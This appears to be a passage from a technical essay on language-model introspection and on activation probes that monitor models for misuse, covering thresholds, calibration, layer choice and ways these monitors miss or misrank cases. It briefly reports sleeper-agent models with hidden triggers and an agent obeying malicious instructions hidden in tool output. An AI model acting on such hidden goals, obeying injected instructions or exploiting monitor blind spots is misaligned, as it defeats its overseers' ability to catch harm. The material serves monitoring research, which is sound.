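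*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found a different circuit in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The researchers injected a concept at one of ten tokens, or at none, and asked the model to give the position or answer "none". Thirty-two attention heads in the middle layers, which they also call gates, influenced whether the model reported a position. One or two "router" heads in a later layer influenced which position it gave. When the researchers combined the gate heads' output from an injection at one token with the router heads' output from an injection at another, the model named the router heads' token 38–40% of the time and the gate heads' token 3–5% of the time.

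Macar's group found that removing whole attention layers barely affected detection. This is compatible with Zou's result because the tasks differ. Macar's injection continued up to the token where the model starts its answer, so an MLP there could respond to it directly. In Zou's task, attention had to carry the signal from an earlier token.

Attention can turn a gradual change into a fairly abrupt one. A head's attention to a token is proportional to $a\,e^{\Delta s}$, where $a$ is the head's attention to that token without the injection and $\Delta s$ is the change in the token's score. If a token starts with 1% of the head's attention and only its score changes, it gets 9% when the score rises by 2.3, 50% when it rises by 4.6 and 91% when it rises by 6.9. If the score rises evenly with the strength of the injection, attention to the token follows the same S-shaped curve as a softmax over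 two answers. Zou's group used only one strength per model, so nobody knows whether the gate heads reach the steep part of that curve.

Their analysis of individual concepts suggests that reports are a poor gauge of how strongly a concept is active. They compared concepts that the models located accurately with concepts that they located poorly, all at the same strength. In the gate heads, the main change in the keys (the vectors that attention matches against) was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large for the accurate group, but the heads' queries picked up that change 1.20 to 1.80 times as strongly. A report therefore depends on how well a concept lines up with the heads that read it, as well as on its strength, so a model could report one concept and miss another that is equally active.

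### An experiment with two concepts

All of these studies vary how much of one concept is present, or whether it is present. Nobody seems to have tested identification and discrimination on the same continuum between two injected concepts, which would be the closest equivalent of the series from "b" to "d". Such a test would also keep the overall disturbance roughly constant, because every step would be a full-strength injection.

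"Death" and "truth" would be a reasonable first pair for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, given how often its late layers picked them out. Let $a$ and $b$ be their vectors, scaled to length 1, and let $\omega$ be the angle between them. The mixtures

$$v_t = \frac{\sin((1-t)\,\omega)\,a + \sin(t\,\omega)\,b}{\sin \omega}$$

all have length 1 and turn by equal angles as $t$ goes from 0 to 1 in, say, twelve steps. The researcher would inject each mixture while the model reads a neutral sentence and remove it before asking anything, as Pearson-Vogel's group did.

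For the identification curve, she would ask the model whether the injected thought was closer to death or to truth. The model should answer with a number, and the number assigned to each concept should change from trial to trial, so that the injection can't simply push the model towards writing "death". For the discrimination curve, she would give the model three sentences. The first two would carry mixtures two steps apart, the third would carry one of those mixtures again, and the model would say which of the first two it matches. In both tasks, she would average logit gaps over every order of the options.

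| What the model can report | Identification curve | Discrimination between mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Only that something is unusual | Flat | At chance everywhere |
| Only which concept is present | Switches from one concept to the other | No better than the labels predict |
| The proportions of the mixture | Rises steadily, gently or steeply | Better than the labels predict, by a similar amount everywhere |
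| The proportions, with a stretched boundary | Rises, with the largest change in logits at the boundary | Better than the labels predict, most of all at the boundary |

If the model detects death more easily than truth, it could still match the sentences by how much the injection disturbs each one instead of by concept. Randomly varying the strength of each injection, within the range where answers stay coherent, would make that strategy useless.

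The mixtures could also produce a false boundary, because perhaps no text puts the model in a state halfway between death and truth. A pair such as "cold" and "hot" would help, because the researcher could compare the mixtures with vectors built from words in between, such as "cool", "lukewarm" and "warm".

She should also repeat the experiment with many pairs of concepts. Models report some concepts much more easily than others, so the switch from one label to the other should often fall far from the middle of the series. If the discrimination peak moves with the switch, the category is probably responsible, but if the peak stays at the midpoint for every pair, the mixing is the more likely cause.

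## What each picture means for monitoring concepts

Language models don't reliably report how strongly a concept is active in them, so anyone who needs to know has to read their activations. Several AI companies already monitor activations to catch requests for help with crimes such as hacking. Whether a concept rises evenly inside the model or jumps partly determines how early such a monitor can warn and whether its score separates mild cases from severe ones.

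### From activations to an alarm

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that look for requests to help with cyberattacks. The work informed the monitors that Google DeepMind now runs on Gemini. While the model processes a request, the probe takes every token's activation at one layer in the middle of the model and turns them all into a single number, $f(X)$. The system raises an alarm if

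$$\sigma(f(X) + b) > \tau$$

Here $X$ is the table of activations, $b$ is an offset, $\tau$ is the threshold, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The training examples had only yes-or-no labels. Kramár's group chose the threshold by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a legitimate cybersecurity question.

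An alarm can trigger a closer check instead of a block. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a first stage that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier, so more false alarms are acceptable at that stage. Kramár and colleagues also tested a version with two thresholds. Requests that score below the lower threshold pass, those above the upper one raise an alarm, and a language model judges the rest. Sending 8% of cases to the language model gave fewer errors than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

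Other monitors update their scores as the model writes. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) presents Reflection AI's probe, which gives a new harm score after every token, so it can raise an alarm before the model finishes.

There are also several ways to find the direction a monitor reads. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, tested one that uses the Recursive Feature Machine, an algorithm that Radhakrishnan and others introduced in 2024. The algorithm trains a non-linear predictor on labelled activations, then finds the directions in which a small change to an activation would most change the prediction, and uses them as concept vectors. To score a sentence, Hazenoot's group averaged the cosines between its activation and each concept vector at every layer. They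 set the threshold on sentences they had not used to find the vectors. A plain linear probe was more accurate than this method in all twelve comparisons, which used sentences about environmental, social and governance matters.

### One danger on two scales

Suppose that the true intensity of danger in a conversation, $s$, runs from 0 to 10. One monitor's score rises evenly, by 0.1 per unit. The other monitor's score is

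$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-2(s - 5)}}$$

| True intensity | Even score | S-shaped score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.00005 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.998 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.9997 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.99995 |

If the danger's intensity rises by one unit with each message and both alarm thresholds are 0.3, the even score triggers an alarm at an intensity of 3. The S-shaped score does so two messages later, at an intensity of 5. One message before that, at an intensity of 4, the S-shaped score is still only 0.12.

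The operator could lower the second threshold to just under 0.018, and both alarms would then go off at 3. Without noise, every threshold on one scale has an exact equivalent on the other, so neither score contains more information.

Noise can break this equivalence. Suppose each score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.05. On the even scale, a completely harmless message is six standard deviations below the 0.3 threshold and almost never causes a false alarm. On the S-shaped scale, it is only 0.36 standard deviations below the 0.018 threshold and causes a false alarm 36% of the time.

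Noise hides small differences at either end of the scale only if it enters after the curve. If the curve comes from the probe's own logistic function, any noise in the activations passes through that function too, and moving the threshold solves the problem. But if the activations themselves change in a step, ordinary variation between texts can hide those differences, and no threshold will recover them.

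A stepped score makes the threshold easier to choose if the operator wants the alarm at the step. Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 moves the alarm only from an intensity of 4.3 to 5.7. On the even scale, the same change would move it from 2 to 8.

With the S-shaped score, severe cases are as hard to rank as mild ones. Between intensities of 7 and 9, it rises by 0.018, about a third of the noise's standard deviation, while the even score rises by 0.2, or four standard deviations. An operator with a hundred alarms and time to read ten could not use the S-shaped score to pick out the worst.

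### Steps that come from training the probe

A score can jump even when the activations don't. Suppose that the activations move perfectly evenly along a direction for danger, and a researcher trains a logistic probe only on extreme examples. She labels texts at intensities of 0 to 2 as safe and texts at 8 to 10 as dangerous. Probes with very different slopes all sort these examples correctly:

| Slope of the probe | Score at 2 | Score at 4 | Score at 6 | Score at 8 |
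|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.998 |
| 4 | 0.00001 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.99999 |

The steepest probe has the lowest training loss because its scores are closest to 0 and 1, and the data contains no intermediate examples that would raise its loss. Unless the researcher penalises large weights, the slope therefore keeps growing as long as training continues.

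Probes can often separate their training examples perfectly, because activations have so many dimensions. *Probing the Probes* (2025) tested 148 concepts with few examples and no penalty on large weights, and logistic regression separated the training examples perfectly for every concept. The steepness of such a probe's output reflects when training stopped, so it isn't evidence that the model represents the concept as a category.

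In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained their probes only on clear cases. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate the stakes of each text from 1 to 10, and discarded everything from 4 to 7. They filtered the test data the same way, so the results can't show how the probes handle the middle of the scale. Alfano's group also trained and tested their probe without the passages that their labelling process couldn't settle.

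For some purposes, extreme examples are enough to train a probe. In Anthropic's *Probes Catch Sleeper Agents*, researchers trained a probe on only the contrast between "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" It predicted when models with a hidden trigger would misbehave, with an AUROC (also called AUC) above 99%. Those models either switched to their hidden goal or didn't, so the probe didn't need to distinguish degrees of misbehavior.

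A researcher can trace the source of a step in a probe's output by first plotting the probe's raw score, before the logistic function, for texts in the middle of the scale. If the score rises evenly, the logistic function produced the step. If it jumps, the representation may only be curved, so the researcher also needs to check the distances between neighbouring texts in the full activations. If the step appears there too, it was present before anyone trained the probe.

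### Probability is not intensity

A well-calibrated probe can still be a poor measure of severity. Calibration usually means that about 90% of texts scored 0.9 belong to the category. If everyone agrees that texts of intensity 7 and 10 are both dangerous, a perfectly calibrated probe should score both close to 1, so its scores would barely distinguish them. For two linear probes, *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) found an average gap of at most 0.01 between the scores and the actual share of texts in the category. The paper suggests that such scores could help detect finer degrees of AI editing, though good calibration alone does not show that they can.

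McKenzie's probes were not well calibrated. A forum post on the same work, *Detecting High Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, reports that they consistently underestimated the stakes compared with GPT-4o's labels.

Training on graded labels addresses the problem more directly. For *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked a model each question 50 times and trained a probe to predict the share of correct answers, as well as training one on simple right-or-wrong labels. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, trained probes on medical claims with four grades of supporting evidence. Each probe gives a probability $p_k$ for each grade $k$, and these combine into one score:

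$$s = 1 \cdot p_1 + 2 \cdot p_2 + 3 \cdot p_3 + 4 \cdot p_4$$

A score of 2.5 is ambiguous because the probe could be splitting most of the probability between grades 2 and 3 or between grades 1 and 4, so an operator should look at the four probabilities as well as the score. Probes could read the grades to some extent in all 22 models, with a median AUROC of 71.8%, while the grades the models gave when asked were no better than chance.

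Hazenoot's group had only yes-or-no labels, so they tested for degree using ten-sentence paragraphs in which they varied the number of sentences about the concept. The rank correlation with that number was 0.82 to 0.93 for the score of a linear probe that averaged over tokens, compared with 0.41 to 0.83 for the concept vectors. But a detector that scores each sentence either 0 or 1 would pass this test perfectly if its scores were averaged, because the test measures how much of a paragraph is about the concept, not how intense the concept is. Hazenoot and colleagues acknowledge that a real test of degree needs texts that people have graded.

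Averaging also works badly for detecting danger, because one extremely dangerous sentence among 99 harmless ones hardly changes the average. Kramár's group instead selected a probe that takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. This makes short dangerous passages easier to detect, but a text with fifty such passages may score little higher than a text with one.

### A graded score with abrupt behaviour

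Activations may change gradually at the layer the monitor reads while the model's behaviour changes abruptly. Refusal may work like this, given the two basins Finlayson's group found. The first table would illustrate this if the even score came from an early layer and the S-shaped column were the chance that the model does something harmful.

A rise in intensity from 4.5 to 5.5 then increases the chance of harm from 27% to 73%, while a rise from 0 to 3 or from 7 to 10 adds less than two percentage points. An alarm that responds to large rises in intensity would therefore go off when behaviour hardly changes and miss the smaller rise that changes it a lot.

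The operator could instead use a curve she has measured to convert each score into a chance of harm, or track how far the score is from the boundary. She should still keep the original score, because at an intensity of 10 the model may be no more likely to act than at 7 but may do something much worse.

Predictions are also least reliable near the boundary. If the monitor's reading is off by up to half a unit, a reading of 5 could mean a 27% to 73% chance of harm, while a reading of 8 means more than 99% even with that error. Kramár's two thresholds suit this case well, because the language model can examine only the requests that the probe can't classify reliably.

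McKenzie's group also sends uncertain cases to a language model, but they select the cases closest to the median score because they don't trust a score of 0.5 to mark where their probe is uncertain. This makes sense for their test data, half of which was high-stakes. In ordinary traffic, where most requests are harmless, the median would fall among typical harmless requests, and their method would send those to the language model.

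The boundary may also differ between settings. Pinto found that the steering strength needed to reach half the effect differed between a chat and a tool-using agent, so operators should measure the behaviour curve in the setting where the monitor will run.

### Which layer to read

Monitors read very different layers. Kramár's group uses a middle layer, and McKenzie's group used layer 31 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B because probes on that layer did best in cross-validation, which tests a probe on examples held back from training. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) compared every layer of four models and found that probes for self-harm worked best 93–97% of the way through the model. These results don't necessarily conflict, since the concepts and models differ, and the self-harm probes read only the last token of a post while McKenzie's best probes combined all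 tokens.

The self-harm study chose its layers by AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. The even and S-shaped scores in the first table rank the cases in the same order, so their AUCs are identical. AUC therefore can't show which layer preserves differences of degree.

Choosing a layer by AUC may even favour one where differences within each group have shrunk. If later layers push clear cases further apart, those cases become easier to sort despite noise, and the AUC goes up. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) found a related pattern in a Llama model that handles both images and text. Scores for examples with and without a concept became more distinct in deeper layers, but mainly among the highest scores. A middling score may then be weak evidence either way, which is a problem for early warning.

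The best layer for early warning is the one where the raw score most closely follows people's ratings of intensity. To predict what the model will do, the best layer is the one where the score best predicts behaviour. These may be different layers, but the model computes every layer anyway, so reading both takes little extra computation. Neither layer has to strongly influence the answer, as Cacioli found with numbers.

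### What a readable direction leaves open

A concept's score can rise without a meaningful change in the text. Gangloff inserted one sentence about a mathematical concept into a text, which raised the score for that concept by 0.15 standard deviations. A language model acting as judge detected that the text was now more about the concept. When Gangloff steered the model towards the concept instead, the resulting text scored 0.21 standard deviations higher, but the judge detected no such change.

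Probes can also respond to wording instead of meaning. The signal that Tayebi Arasteh found came largely from the words in the claims and did not transfer to other medical topics or grading systems. One of McKenzie's probes marked "I took my food delivery via the emergency exit" as high-stakes, presumably because of the word "emergency".

Behaviour is harder still to predict. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, studied an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B that sometimes obeyed malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. The agent attempted each case ten times. A probe that read the activations just after the agent received the instructions predicted which attempts would be unsafe with an AUROC of 0.92. But at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. Gao had planned to require at least 40 such cases, so the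 zero is an imprecise estimate, but it shows that a high AUROC doesn't ensure good detection at a particular threshold. McKenzie's best probe had an average AUROC above 0.95 on the development data, yet it caught only 43% of high-stakes cases in the test data at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

OpenAI's *Investigating Task Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders* found that combining a probe with a plain-language question to the model about the text worked better than either alone, although the question takes extra computation.

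### Calibrating a monitor on graded texts

The following procedure would show how a monitor's score relates to intensity and behaviour.

1. Write about twenty situations, each in eleven versions that run from harmless to extremely dangerous. Keep the length and vocabulary as similar as possible, and include some mild versions with alarming words.
2. Have at least ten people rate each version from 0 to 10, in random order, and average their ratings. The intended level is only the writer's guess.
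3. Train one probe on the extreme versions and another on all the ratings, using half of the situations. Use the other half for everything that follows.
4. At several layers, plot each probe's raw score against the ratings, along with its spread across situations. Measure the distances between neighbouring versions in the full activations too.
5. Sample the model's response to each version 50 times and plot the share of harmful responses against the same ratings. When the true share is 50%, an estimate from 50 samples is typically off by about 7 percentage points.

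Plotting both curves against people's ratings matters because a step may come from the texts. If every situation gets much worse between versions 5 and 6, the ratings will jump there too, and so should the score.

| Raw score against ratings | Behaviour against ratings | Consequence for the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Even at every layer | Gradual | The threshold can go anywhere, and the score can rank cases by severity |
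| Even in early layers, stepped in late ones | Abrupt | Read an early layer for warning and severity, and use the behaviour curve to judge how close the model is to acting |
| Stepped at every layer, as are the distances | Abrupt | Warnings come only near the step, and ranking by severity needs another method |
| Stepped only for the probe trained on extremes | Gradual or abrupt | Use the probe trained on all the ratings |

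The threshold needs a separate set of ordinary, harmless cases. Gao works out how many it takes to be 95% confident that false alarms won't exceed a rate $\alpha$:

$$m \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - \alpha)}$$

Setting the threshold at the highest score among 59 independent harmless cases gives about 95% confidence that at most 5% of harmless cases will score above it. If more than 5% of harmless cases scored above the threshold, the chance that none of the 59 did would be less than $0.95^{59}$, or about 4.8%. For a rate of 1%, the same confidence requires 299 cases.

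A case should be the unit over which the operator wants to count false alarms, such as a step, a task or a conversation. If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of ten independent steps, about 40% of harmless tasks will set it off at least once. Alfano's group set its thresholds per conversation because one false alarm can interrupt the whole session.

The cases also have to resemble those the monitor will be used on. In Gao's experiment, thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% and 20.0% on new cases. Reflection AI's threshold, meant to give 5% false alarms, gave 5.4% on similar test conversations but only 0.6% on ordinary coding sessions. Updating the model is another reason to repeat the whole procedure. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that a probe depends on the geometry of the model version it was trained on.
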